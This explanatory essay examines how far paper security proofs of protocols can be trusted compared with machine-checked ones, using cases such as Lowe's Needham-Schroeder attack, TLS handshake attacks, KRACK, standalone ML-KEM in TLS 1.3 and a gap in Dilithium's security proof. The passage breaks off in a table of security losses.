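# How far paper proofs of security protocols can be trusted before a machine has checked them

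## What a proof of a security protocol claims, and what a machine check adds

A security protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two or more parties exchange to achieve a goal despite an attacker. A car and its key fob follow one to unlock the door, and a browser and a bank's server follow another, TLS, before exchanging account details. Designers usually publish a protocol with a proof that it meets its goal. This is usually a paper proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose and checked only by people. When researchers redo such proofs in a form that a computer can check, they often find gaps, and occasionally they find that the protocol itself does not work. Anyone who relies on a paper proof must therefore decide how far to trust it. The same question applies to proposals to certify AI systems by proof.

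"This protocol is secure" means that a specification holds in every run a model allows, whatever the attacker does with the powers included in the model. The model is a mathematical description of the protocol, the parties and the attacker, and the specification is a formal statement of what must happen or must never happen. Toorani (2016), in *Security Protocols in a Nutshell*, describes attackers as actors who need not follow the protocol's rules and who may run many sessions at once. Toorani adds that if real attackers can do something the model excludes, the proof is useless against them.

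A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program has verified each of its steps. People (and now AI systems) write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq in which a small core program does the checking. Mechanization is the work of turning a paper proof into a machine-checked one. A model checker instead searches the reachable states of a model, usually one of limited size, for a violation. If it finds none, that rules out violations only for a system of that size.

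### Three kinds of proof

A symbolic proof treats cryptography as perfect. Messages are terms rather than strings of bits, and the only way to get *m* out of Enc(*m*, *k*) is to hold the key *k* and apply the equation Dec(Enc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*. The attacker can read, block and recombine messages, but can decrypt only with keys it already has. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, and that the attacks of interest are those that bypass encryption. But Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues warn in *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, that ignoring a valid equation implicitly weakens the attacker.

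A reduction deals with real bit strings and with probabilities. It is a proof that any successful attack on a scheme would also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as computing discrete logarithms. The result often has numbers in it: a scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for time at most *t* succeeds with probability at most ε. Cryptographers usually get there by "game hopping". They describe the attack as a game, then change the game a little at a time until they can calculate the attacker's chance of winning. If *p*₀ is the chance in the original game, *p*ₙ the chance in the last one, and δᵢ a bound on how much the *i*-th change can matter, then

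*p*₀ ≤ *p*ₙ + δ₁ + … + δₙ.

Many of the δs come from their own reductions, which show that an attacker whose success depended on the change could solve the hard problem. If one δ is wrong, or one change has an effect that nobody noticed, the proof does not support the final bound.

Proofs about distributed protocols, in which many machines must act together even though some of them fail, rely mostly on invariants. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves, so it always holds. Suppose machines vote on a value, and a value wins when a majority of the machines has voted for it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so if "no machine has voted for two different values" is an invariant, two different values can never both win. This is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. A proof that some value eventually wins would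 establish liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens, and needs other arguments.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Its goal is mutual authentication: Alice should end up sure that she is talking to Bob, and Bob that he is talking to Alice. Each of them has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a secret key, which alone can decrypt it. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for a single run. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. With `{m}Kb` for the message *m* encrypted with Bob's public key, the other three are:

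1. A → B: `{Na, A}Kb`
2. B → A: `{Na, Nb}Ka`
3. A → B: `{Nb}Kb`

Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. When her nonce comes back, she concludes that Bob is there. Bob uses his own nonce in the same way to check that Alice is there.

In 1989 Needham himself helped to formalize this reasoning. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) set out what is now called BAN logic, a system for deriving what each party may believe as messages arrive. Roughly, one rule says that if Alice believes a number is a secret between her and Bob, and she receives a statement together with that number, she may believe that Bob once made the statement. If she also knows that the statement is fresh, she may believe that he still holds to it. Burrows and colleagues applied such rules to the three messages and concluded that each party learns of a secret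 that the other accepts as shared only between the two of them, and that Alice and Bob could then use the two nonces to exchange data or keys securely. They also found a weakness in the other four messages, which timestamps would fix, because the parties must assume that the public keys from the server are current.

Six years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that Bob can complete a run with someone who is not Alice. The intruder, I, is a legitimate user of the network with a public key `Ki`, and Alice starts a session with him. I(A) stands for the intruder posing as Alice.

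| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I: `{Na, A}Ki` | Alice opens an ordinary session with the intruder, who decrypts the message and learns her nonce. |
| 2 | I(A) → B: `{Na, A}Kb` | The intruder encrypts the same contents for Bob, as if Alice were calling him. |
| 3 | B → I(A): `{Na, Nb}Ka` | Bob answers with his own nonce. The intruder intercepts the answer but cannot read it. |
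| 4 | I → A: `{Na, Nb}Ka` | The intruder passes it on to Alice unchanged. It has exactly the form of the reply she is waiting for. |
| 5 | A → I: `{Nb}Ki` | Alice decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce back to her partner, the intruder, who can now read it. |
| 6 | I(A) → B: `{Nb}Kb` | Bob gets his nonce back and concludes that he is talking to Alice. |

Nobody has broken any encryption, and Alice has followed the rules throughout. In effect, she has decrypted Bob's message for the intruder, who now knows both nonces, the numbers meant to authenticate later messages. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, the intruder can send him both nonces with an order to move £1,000 from Alice's account to the intruder's.

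The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes `{B, Na, Nb}Ka`. When the intruder forwards this message to Alice at step 4, she finds Bob's name where she expects the intruder's, and stops.

An assumption about who could be dishonest had hidden the attack. Burrows and colleagues allowed for hostile intruders, but wrote near the start that they made no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being a party to the protocol. Their attacker was therefore an outsider, whereas Lowe's is an insider with whom Alice has chosen to talk. Their derivation took as a premise Bob's initial belief that his nonce is a secret between him and Alice. That belief is false from step 5 of the attack onward. Lowe later called the 1989 proof incorrect, but one can also read it as a valid derivation from premises that exclude the attack. On that reading,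 a machine would have accepted it. Burrows and colleagues had checked their reasoning about some protocols mechanically.

Lowe's three-page note of 1995 mentions no tool, although retellings often credit the discovery to a model checker. It presents the attack as something to follow by hand and only conjectures that the repaired protocol is safe. A year later, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe published a model of Alice, Bob and the intruder as communicating processes. The intruder could overhear or intercept messages, decrypt those meant for him, build new ones from nonces he knew, and replay what he could not read. The specification was that Bob commits to a session with Alice only if Alice has started one with him. Lowe used the model checker FDR to search the runs of this small system for a violation, and it found the attack he had already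 reported. It found no fault in Alice's corresponding assurance about Bob. It also found no attack on the repaired protocol, with one initiator, one responder and a single nonce each. Such checks typically took less than two minutes.

For larger systems, with more users and many sessions at once, Lowe proved by hand that any attack would imply an attack on the small system. The result for the repaired protocol therefore relied on both a machine check and a paper proof, and Lowe listed its assumptions. One was that an intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. This can fail under cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, and then the proof does not apply.

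Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with real encryption schemes in place of perfect ones. In *StrandsRocq*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2025) mechanized a classic paper proof of the repaired protocol in Rocq. They had to fix a few mistakes in its lemmas and proofs, though the security result still held. The paper proof had these errors even though the protocol is very well known and has only three messages.

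### Where assurance can fail

Barbosa and colleagues distinguish faulty arguments from unsuitable models, and security designs from their implementations. They add that tools have bugs too. Someone deciding whether to rely on a protocol therefore has four places to look for problems: the argument, the model, the implementation and the tools.

1. The statement. A theorem can be true and yet leave out an attack, a mode of use or a goal that matters. That is a statement error, and the 1989 analysis is an example if one takes its premises as part of the theorem.
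2. The argument. An argument error is a step that does not follow, whether or not the theorem is true, like the mistakes that Busi and colleagues repaired.
3. The step from design to code. Programmers have to settle data formats, session handling and optimizations for speed, about which the proof may be silent, and a correct program can still leak a key through the time it takes to run.
4. The checker and the rest of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a machine-checked guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. A bug in the proof assistant belongs here.

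A machine check of the proof addresses the second item and, by itself, little else. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, observes that referees who have a computer-checked proof can spend far less time worrying that the theorem is wrong. They still have to find out what the theorem is. According to Barbosa and colleagues, most security proofs rest on implicit assumptions, and even experts can find it hard to reconstruct the full statement.

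Formalizing also helps somewhat to make the statement precise. To build an intruder process, Lowe had to decide whether the intruder was a registered user, and once he decided it was, the search took minutes. But BAN logic was also a formal system, designed to make assumptions explicit. It exposed the assumption about stale keys, but its designers had to state the one about dishonest insiders themselves, in plain English, as a limit on scope, and it went unchallenged until 1995.

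### Who reads the proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a well-known argument, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that the machine check is the wrong place to look for confidence. They wrote that a proof on its own settles little. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it, finding errors along the way. This can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found the flaw, without using formal logic. De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verifications of programs can never go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull, and "nobody is ever going to read" them. Their second objection has held up better. People's requirements for a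 program are informal and the specification is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal, and no proof can cover it.

Their target was program verification, and the paper drew quick objections. Leslie Lamport answered in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, and that it left readers to choose between no verification and a naive version of it. A more direct reply for protocols and cryptography is that paper proofs in these fields are often long and dull themselves and do not get the readers that the social process needs, so a program that checks the parts nobody reads displaces no reader. Barthe (2014) opened the lecture *Computer-aided cryptographic proofs* with two admissions by cryptographers. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had written in the mid-2000s that many cryptographic proofs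 had become "essentially unverifiable", and Shai Halevi that cryptographers produce more proofs than they carefully verify, so that some published ones are wrong. Halevi (2005), in *A plausible approach to computer-aided cryptographic proofs*, therefore asked for a tool to take over the mundane parts.

The Needham-Schroeder protocol does not fully support either side. It was short and famous, and its readers included one of its own designers, who used a formal logic, yet no one published the attack for seventeen years. The problem concerned who could take part in the protocol, which is part of what a theorem covers, and De Millo and colleagues were right that only people can check that. A machine check does reduce what they have to read from the whole argument to the statement, its definitions and its assumptions.

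## Reading the theorem: what the TLS proofs covered and left out

TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, has an unusual number of security proofs, but several attacks on it fell outside every proof of the time. These attacks did not refute the theorems, because they used a combination of features or a role that the theorems did not cover. Anyone who had read only that TLS was "proved secure" would have assumed that these cases were covered. Such gaps are statement errors, and finding one means comparing the theorem with the standard.

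A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The server sends a certificate tying its name to a public key, and the two sides agree on a shared secret. Each then sends a Finished message, a keyed checksum of the handshake so far, to confirm that both have seen the same messages. The server can also ask the client for a certificate and a signature. Resumption and renegotiation complicate this. In resumption, a client that has connected before starts from the old secret and skips the certificates. In renegotiation, which existed up to TLS 1.2, the parties run a new handshake inside an open connection, for example when the user requests a page that requires a client certificate.

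### The triple handshake

By 2013 cryptographers had paper proofs for the main TLS 1.2 handshakes. After a 2009 attack on renegotiation, the IETF, which standardizes TLS, changed the protocol so that each renegotiation repeats the Finished values of the previous handshake, which ties the new handshake to the old one. In a separate 2013 proof, Florian Giesen, Florian Kohlar and Douglas Stebila showed that this change gave good protection against renegotiation attacks, but their model did not include resumption.

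A year later Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues published *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, which describes an attack that needs all three kinds of handshake. Alice, who has a client certificate, connects to a server run by the attacker, Charlie. Charlie wants Bob's server to mistake him for Alice.

1. Alice runs a full handshake with Charlie while he runs one with Bob, and he copies the random numbers from each connection to the other. In one common mode, Alice chooses a secret and encrypts it for Charlie, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for Bob. TLS 1.2 computed the master secret, from which all other keys come, from that secret and the random numbers alone. Both connections therefore have the same master secret. Their Finished messages still differ, because the two handshakes contain different server certificates.
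2. Alice resumes her session with Charlie, who relays the messages to Bob. A resumed handshake contains no certificates, so the messages on the two connections are now identical, and so are the Finished values.
3. Charlie sends Bob a request that requires a client certificate, and Bob starts a renegotiation. Charlie passes the messages between Bob and Alice. The repair of 2009 compares the previous Finished values, which match. Alice signs, and Bob may attribute to her what Charlie sent before she did.

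The renegotiation proof relied on the previous Finished values to identify the connection. These values identify it after a full handshake but not after a resumed one, and the theorem covered only full handshakes. The IETF later fixed the underlying flaw by computing the master secret from a hash of the whole handshake, including the certificates.

### TLS 1.3, revision 10

The IETF's working group invited researchers to analyse the design of TLS 1.3 before anyone deployed it. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled revision 10 of the draft in Tamarin, a tool that searches for proofs and attacks in the symbolic model. Their model let the initial handshake, resumption and a mode in which the client sends data immediately run together in any number of connections. They proved that the server is who it claims to be, that the client is too if it authenticates,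 that session keys stay secret even if long-term keys leak later, and that nobody can tamper with the handshake. Tamarin could not find the full proofs unaided, so the researchers inspected its partial proofs and supplied intermediate lemmas.

Revision 10 did not appear to let a client present a certificate on a resumed connection. The working group planned to add this. Cremers and colleagues extended their model with what they took to be the intended feature and found an attack using Tamarin. A PSK (pre-shared key) in the steps below is a secret that both sides already hold, here from an earlier handshake.

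1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. The first connection yields PSK₁ and the second PSK₂.
2. Alice resumes her session with Charlie and sends a random number, *nc*. Charlie uses the same *nc* to resume his session with Bob. Bob replies with his own random number, *ns*, and a Finished message computed with PSK₂. Charlie passes on *ns* but computes a new Finished message for Alice with PSK₁. When Alice's Finished message arrives, he likewise replaces it with one that Bob will accept.
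3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires client authentication. Bob requests a certificate and signature, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice. She signs a hash of the handshake messages, which leaves out the Finished messages. Charlie forwards her signature to Bob, who accepts it as Charlie's own authentication.

The signature is valid on both connections because everything the hash covers is easy to copy. Scott (2015) explained in *Revision 10*, the team's report to the working group, that the hash covered the two random numbers but neither the server's Finished message nor its certificate, which a resumed handshake doesn't have. Cremers and colleagues likened the attack to the triple handshake. In this attack, though, Charlie doesn't need the two connections to share a secret, and afterwards he still holds the keys to a connection that Bob believes is Alice's.

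The fix made the client's signature cover the server's Finished message. Charlie cannot copy that message from one connection to the other, because it depends on the PSK. A pending proposal already contained this change, though the working group did not know that security depended on it. Scott urged the group to adopt the proposal, and it did so in revision 11.

This flaw was in a planned extension to a draft. Nobody had proved the extended design secure on paper, so this was not a failed paper proof. It is evidence that modelling a feature before adding it can be worthwhile. The theorem about revision 10 remained true, but it did not cover revision 11, which included the new feature.

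While modelling revision 18, the same group found a subtler problem with client certificates sent after the handshake. Unlike a client that authenticates during the handshake, one that authenticates afterwards can't be sure that the server will know whom its later data comes from, because the server's later messages are the same whether or not it has processed the certificate. Suppose a server stores data from authenticated clients securely and writes everything else to a public log. A client that has just sent its certificate might then send a secret and have it published. The group did not call this an immediate attack, but showed in Tamarin that the counterexamples disappeared if the parties changed keys after the client's authentication. The behaviour was still present in draft 21, which Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2017).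 The final standard leaves it to the application to tell the client whether the server considers it authenticated.

### No single proof covered everything

TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts, and the 2017 paper describes analyses going out of date within months. It compares its coverage with that of two sets of models in ProVerif, another symbolic tool, one from the CELLOS consortium and the other from Bhargavan and colleagues. Reductions have had similar limits. *Key-schedule Security for the TLS 1.3 Standard* (Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) observes that some earlier reductions, for instance, covered resumption but not the choice between algorithms, and others did the reverse. It says that the standard still lacked a full security proof four years after it was finalized, and gives a security proof for the key schedule, the part that computes all the keys.

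| Analysis | What it analysed | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELLOS | Draft 11 | The initial Diffie-Hellman handshake | All other modes |
| Bhargavan and colleagues | Draft 18 | Most modes, and attacks that force a weaker version or algorithm | Client certificates sent after the handshake |
| Cremers and colleagues (2017) | Draft 21 | All handshake modes, and six of the eight properties claimed in the draft | Forced downgrades, and keeping the parties' identities hidden |
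| Brzuska and colleagues | Final standard | Every key derivation, with all modes and algorithms | Any link between keys and the identities of their holders |

The second and third rows show why a reader cannot just choose the most comprehensive model. The ProVerif models covered downgrade attacks, which the 2017 Tamarin model omitted. But they could not reveal the mismatch found in revision 18 because they left out the feature that caused it.

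### Selfie

The last gap in the table matters for an attack published in 2019, a year after TLS 1.3 became a standard. Two parties can agree on a PSK outside TLS, for instance by installing it on both machines, and then use it instead of certificates to authenticate each other. This works on the reasoning that if only Alice and Bob hold the key, a valid message that Alice receives but did not send must have come from Bob.

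Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, pointed out that when Alice receives a message authenticated with the key she shares with Bob, she may have sent it herself. In some networks every machine acts as both client and server. Alice, as a client, opens a connection to Bob. The attacker intercepts her first message and sends it back to her as if Bob were opening a connection. Alice, now as a server, checks the message against the shared key, accepts it and replies. The attacker returns the reply to her client side, where it passes every check. Alice completes the handshake in both roles and believes she is connected to Bob, who has received nothing. The attacker has only redirected messages and never learns the key. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation.

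Reflection attacks were already well known, but the paper proofs, symbolic analyses and computer-aided reductions developed alongside TLS 1.3 had all missed this one. Nadim Kobeissi, who co-wrote one of the formal analyses, defended the work in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019). He agreed that the attack was valid and that the working group should have caught it, but thought its practical effect very limited, because a client that receives its own messages back will most likely treat them as corrupt data and close the connection. He also argued that the analyses had targeted much worse attacks. Some had ruled out the triple handshake attack and Logjam, an attack on weak Diffie-Hellman parameters, even when TLS 1.3 ran alongside TLS 1.2. A client talking to itself was outside each study's stated scope.

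Kobeissi also explained how his own team's models had missed the attack:

- The symbolic models treated authentication with a PSK as correct if it took place between holders of that key. A client that authenticated itself to itself met this condition.
- In the computational models, the kind used for reductions, one client and one server shared each PSK. This amounts to a defence against Selfie, but the standard did not require it.

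His point about scope is fair to the researchers who wrote the proofs, since they did not claim to exclude the attack. It is less help to users of TLS, who would expect "mutual authentication" to mean that the other party is someone else. The attack did not violate the specification in the symbolic models, so no amount of checking would have exposed it. The argument about corrupt data is convincing for a browser, which does not act as a web server. It is weaker for the networks of peers that Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where any machine can process a request. For example, a machine that asked its partner to keep a backup could end up storing the backup itself and wrongly record that a second copy existed.

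The remedies include using such keys only with server certificates, or giving each key to a single client and a single server. Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce the second rule in practice. Brzuska and colleagues say in their introduction that their 2022 key-schedule proof does not exclude reflection attacks either.

### KRACK: a secret key, installed twice

An attack on Wi-Fi shows the same problem where a handshake passes its key to the rest of the system. WPA2, for years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, uses a four-message handshake to give a device and an access point a fresh session key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side authenticates the other. Both results hold, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that lets someone within radio range decrypt traffic.

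On receiving the third message, the device installs the session key and begins to encrypt. It combines the key with a packet counter to produce a stream of bits, *s*, and sends each packet *p* as *c* = *p* ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. This is safe only if no counter value ever occurs twice with the same key. The attacker blocks the fourth message, in which the device confirms receipt. The access point assumes that its third message was lost and sends it again, as the standard requires. The device then installs the same key a second time, and this resets the counter. The next packets reuse bit streams from earlier ones, and for any two packets encrypted with the same stream

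*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can therefore calculate the other without learning the key. Vanhoef explained that the earlier proofs had not modelled how devices install the key. They established what the key was and who held it, but not when a device should start using it or what should happen if the same message arrived twice. The main fix is never to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a Tamarin model that included counters and repeated messages, and used it to prove the fixed protocol secure.

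### Replacing a component: ML-KEM in 2026

A theorem can also stop applying because the protocol changes under it. TLS 1.3 normally uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, the server picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ, and both can calculate the same secret because

(*g*ˣ)ʸ = (*g*ʸ)ˣ.

A large quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman, so the IETF is adding ML-KEM, a key encapsulation mechanism that should resist one, to TLS. The client sends a public key, the server uses it to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and the client recovers the secret from the ciphertext. Many connections already use a hybrid of ML-KEM and Diffie-Hellman. A separate draft would allow ML-KEM on its own.

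In May, Sardar (2026) argued in *Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* that standalone ML-KEM invalidates the existing ProVerif proofs of TLS. Those proofs use the equation above as a rule for computing shared secrets, and ML-KEM has no such rule. The document is on the IETF's site, but it is an individual contribution and does not represent the IETF's view. In an early June revision, *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, Sardar listed the affected proofs, including models by Bhargavan and colleagues and some of his own. He stressed that an invalidated proof means only that the design needs a new proof, not that it is insecure.

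Sardar wanted the working group to send the draft to its panel for formal analysis, but the group's chairs had already decided against that. Joseph Salowey gave their reasons in February: ML-KEM fits into a well-defined place in TLS without changing the protocol itself, and the panel exists to assess such changes. Kobeissi (2026) quoted his message with disapproval. Preuß Mattsson (2026) replied to Sardar that a symbolic proof would be valuable but not necessary, because other proofs already supported the use of mechanisms like ML-KEM in TLS 1.3. The proofs Sardar listed for standalone ML-KEM were paper proofs.

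The new proof arrived within weeks. In *FATT Chance*, Kobeissi (2026) replaced the Diffie-Hellman rule in the ProVerif models with a description of key encapsulation and compared the three options. Standalone ML-KEM is secure as long as ML-KEM itself is, and the hybrid is secure as long as either of its components is. Unless the two sides also share a PSK, an attacker who obtains the standalone version's only secret can not only break confidentiality but also forge the server's Finished message and make a client complete a handshake that no server completed. Kobeissi found no attack that exploited the difference between the two roles, even when one party played both.

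Sardar accepted the result. In a later version of his document, *Analysis of Hybrid Key Establishment and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, he dropped "risks" from the title and wrote that the asymmetry is not a problem, though he still preferred the hybrid. Stein (2026), who reviewed the new model on the working group's mailing list, found the outcome reassuring but hardly surprising. In his view, the equation was only a way to show that two parties share a secret, and recovering the secret from a ciphertext shows the same thing. He was not sure that the model covered every edge case, such as a mechanism that reports failure. Another participant, Rich Salz, warned against giving too much weight to one person's work before peer review.

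Both sides were partly right, since the old proofs did not cover the new design, but the chairs' expectation that ML-KEM would fit held in the cases Kobeissi analysed. However, Kobeissi described the setting for the result about roles as one in which only the server authenticates, and the attack on the extension of revision 10 concerned client authentication. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened the final round of comments on the standalone draft on 30 July.

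### Questions to put to a theorem

These cases suggest what to ask of any proof about a protocol, whether people or a machine have checked it.

1. Which version of the protocol does it cover? NIST, the US standards agency, announced in November 2026 that it will align its guidance with RFC 9846, a newer specification of TLS 1.3 than the one most of the proofs address. Someone has to check whether the differences matter to the proof. NIST (2026) also still expects some servers to support TLS 1.2, so the older proofs remain relevant.
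2. Can all the modes run together in the model, in many sessions at once, with secrets carried over from one session to another? If there is a separate proof for each mode, is there also an argument that they are safe in combination?
3. Who may take part, and in which roles? Check whether a registered user can be dishonest, whether one machine can be both client and server, and how many parties can hold the same key.
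4. Which secrets may the attacker obtain, and when? TLS 1.3 should protect past sessions if a long-term key leaks later, but its designers do not claim this for connections that rely on a PSK alone. They also do not claim that TLS stops an attacker from replaying data sent before the handshake is complete.
5. What does each party know at the end? "Authenticated" can mean that the other side holds a certain key, that it is a particular party, or that both sides agree on who has authenticated.
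6. Where does the model stop? Lost messages, repeated messages, error handling and the installation of keys may all lie beyond it.
7. What does the proof assume about the cryptography, and does the algorithm in use meet those assumptions?

The answers may be scattered across definitions and appendices. For draft 21, Cremers and colleagues made them easier to find by publishing an annotated copy of the TLS specification showing which parts they had modelled, how, and what they had simplified.

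## Checking the argument: gaps in cryptographic reductions

A theorem can cover every feature of a protocol that matters and still not follow from its proof. In a reduction, the step that fails is often the bound on a single game hop. The usual way to get such a bound is to show that two games run identically unless some rare event occurs, such as the attacker guessing a long random number. If *p* and *p*′ are the attacker's chances of winning the two games, then

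|*p* − *p*′| ≤ Pr[the rare event],

because every run without the event ends the same way in both.

Authors who argue like this have to think of every way in which the attacker could notice the change. If they miss one, the final bound lacks a term but looks exactly like a correct bound in which that term is zero, so referees who check the terms on the page find nothing wrong. The omission is harder to make in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for this kind of argument, because the user has to prove either that two games give the same results or that the difference is below some bound.

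### The signing loop in Dilithium

Dilithium is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST selected it in 2022 and standardized it in 2024 as ML-DSA. The scheme is based on a three-message protocol for proving one's identity. The prover sends a commitment *w*, the verifier replies with a random challenge *c*, and the prover uses a secret key to compute a response *z*. To sign a message *m*, the signer plays both roles and computes the challenge as *c* = *H*(*w*, *m*), where *H* is a hash function.

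The response has the form *z* = *y* + *cs*, where *s* is part of the secret key and *y* is random. Publishing every *z* would leak *s*. Suppose *y* is a whole number between −100 and 100 and *cs* is 3. Then *z* can reach 103 but never −98, and someone who sees enough responses can work out the 3. If the signer publishes only responses between −90 and 90, every value in that range is equally likely for any *cs* between −10 and 10. Dilithium's signer therefore discards any attempt that fails a test of this kind and starts again with a new *y*. Cryptographers call this method Fiat-Shamir with aborts. At the lowest of Dilithium's three security levels, about three attempts in four fail.

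The security proof has to show that seeing signatures does not help an attacker forge one. The reduction must therefore answer the attacker's requests for signatures without the secret key. To allow this, the proof treats *H* as a random oracle, a table with a random entry for every input, which the attacker can query only one input at a time. The reduction controls the table, so it can pick the challenge first, construct a commitment and response to fit, and then write the challenge into the table. As an intermediate step, the proof replaces the real signing procedure, Sign, with another called Trans.

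| Step | Sign | Trans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a commitment *w* | Draw a commitment *w* |
| 2 | Look up *c* = *H*(*w*, *m*) | Draw a new random *c* |
| 3 | Compute *z*, and go back to step 1 if the attempt fails | Compute *z*, and go back to step 1 if the attempt fails |
| 4 | Leave the table alone | Write *c* into the table as *H*(*w*, *m*) |
| 5 | Return *w* and *z* | Return *w* and *z* |

The obvious risk is that an attacker who looked up *H*(*w*, *m*) before the signer drew *w* may see the entry change. A second risk comes from failed attempts. When an attempt fails, Sign keeps the failed challenge in the table as the entry for that *w*. Trans records only accepted attempts, so the entry for that *w* is still random and may well be one that would have led to acceptance. The table under Trans therefore ends up with slightly too many such entries.

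### A toy case with two commitments

Suppose there are only two possible commitments, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the signer draws each with probability 1/2. For a given message the table holds one random bit for each, and an attempt succeeds if the bit is 1. The attacker asks for one signature and then looks up the bit of the commitment that the signature did not use. Under Sign there are four equally likely tables:

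| Bits of *w*₁ and *w*₂ | Result of signing | Bit of the unused commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Never ends | None |
| 1 and 0 | Uses *w*₁ | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | Uses *w*₂ | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Uses whichever comes first | 1 |

Given that signing ends, the unused commitment has bit 1 with probability 1/3. Under Trans, signing always ends eventually, and it writes only the accepted bit into the table. The other entry remains a random bit, which is 1 with probability 1/2. The two probabilities therefore differ by 1/6 after a single signature, and the attacker can exploit this even if it looked nothing up beforehand. A proof that accounts only for earlier lookups would give a difference of zero.

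With a large number *N* of equally likely commitments, the difference at any one unused commitment shrinks to about 1/(2(*N* − 1)). The signer still discards one attempt on average, but the attacker does not know which of the other *N* − 1 commitments it was. Dilithium has so many possible commitments that, at its lowest security level, the best guess at one is right with probability at most about 2⁻⁴⁰³ on average over keys, leaving aside unlucky keys that turn up with probability at most 2⁻²⁰⁹. An attacker will practically never look up a discarded commitment, but may see many signatures and compute many hashes, so the proof has to account for the risk across all of them.

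### Two teams, two repairs

In 2023, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found a gap in a 2018 proof while formalizing a variant of it in EasyCrypt, as they report in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*. Eike Kiltz, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Christian Schaffner, who had written the 2018 proof to cover quantum attackers, confirmed the gap. Dilithium's submission to NIST had relied on their proof. A 2012 proof by Lyubashevsky omitted the same step, but its final bound still held because the rest of the analysis was loose enough to absorb the extra term.

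A second team, Devevey, Fallahpour and colleagues, found the gap independently, apparently by hand. Their paper, *A Detailed Analysis of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts*, shows that published analyses of such signatures asserted without proof that the two games were identical, on the intuition that the attacker never sees the failed attempts, so what happens to them cannot matter. They found the flaw in five works. In a sixth, from 2017, an appendix seems to acknowledge the difficulty but does not deal with all of it. They also constructed a scheme for which the top row of the toy table is a real problem, because signing never ends for a few hash tables and the expected signing time is therefore infinite.

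They found two more errors in the 2018 proof. It assumed that the challenges in different attempts were independent, although two attempts can draw the same commitment and so get the same challenge. It also counted simulation error only for the signatures the attacker requests, although each hash query in that proof triggered a simulation too. Barbosa and colleagues write that formal verification would have exposed the gap earlier. That is plausible, but careful readers found more errors in the old proof than the paper on the mechanization had reported.

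The repair inserts a procedure called Prog between Sign and Trans. Like Trans, Prog draws a new challenge for each attempt, but it writes every challenge into the table, including those from failed attempts.

- From Sign to Prog, the attacker can notice the change only by having looked up a commitment before the signer drew it.
- From Prog to Trans, the tables differ only at failed commitments. The attacker has never seen these, and can notice the change only by looking one up later.
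- From Trans to the simulator, which needs no secret key, the accepted attempts look the same or nearly so.

The loop has no fixed limit, so the proof changes one attempt at a time, and there are infinitely many hops. Their total is finite because later attempts are less and less likely to happen. If an attempt fails with probability *p*, the signer gets past *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ, and 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). Let the attacker see *n* signatures and make *h* hash queries, let ε be the chance of guessing a commitment, averaged over all but the unlucky keys, and let δ be the chance of an unlucky key. Against a classical attacker, one without a quantum computer, the hops then cost at most

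2*n*(*h* + *n* + 1)ε/(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* + 1)ε/(2(1 − *p*)²) + δ.

The bound for quantum attackers contains the square root of ε in place of ε, which makes it much weaker. Dilithium's designers had put this loss at 2⁻²⁵⁴ for all security levels. The corrected figures allow the attacker 2⁶⁴ signatures and at least 2¹²⁸ hash queries:

| NIST security level | Loss against a classical attacker | Loss against a quantum attacker |
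|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2⁻²⁰⁶ | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
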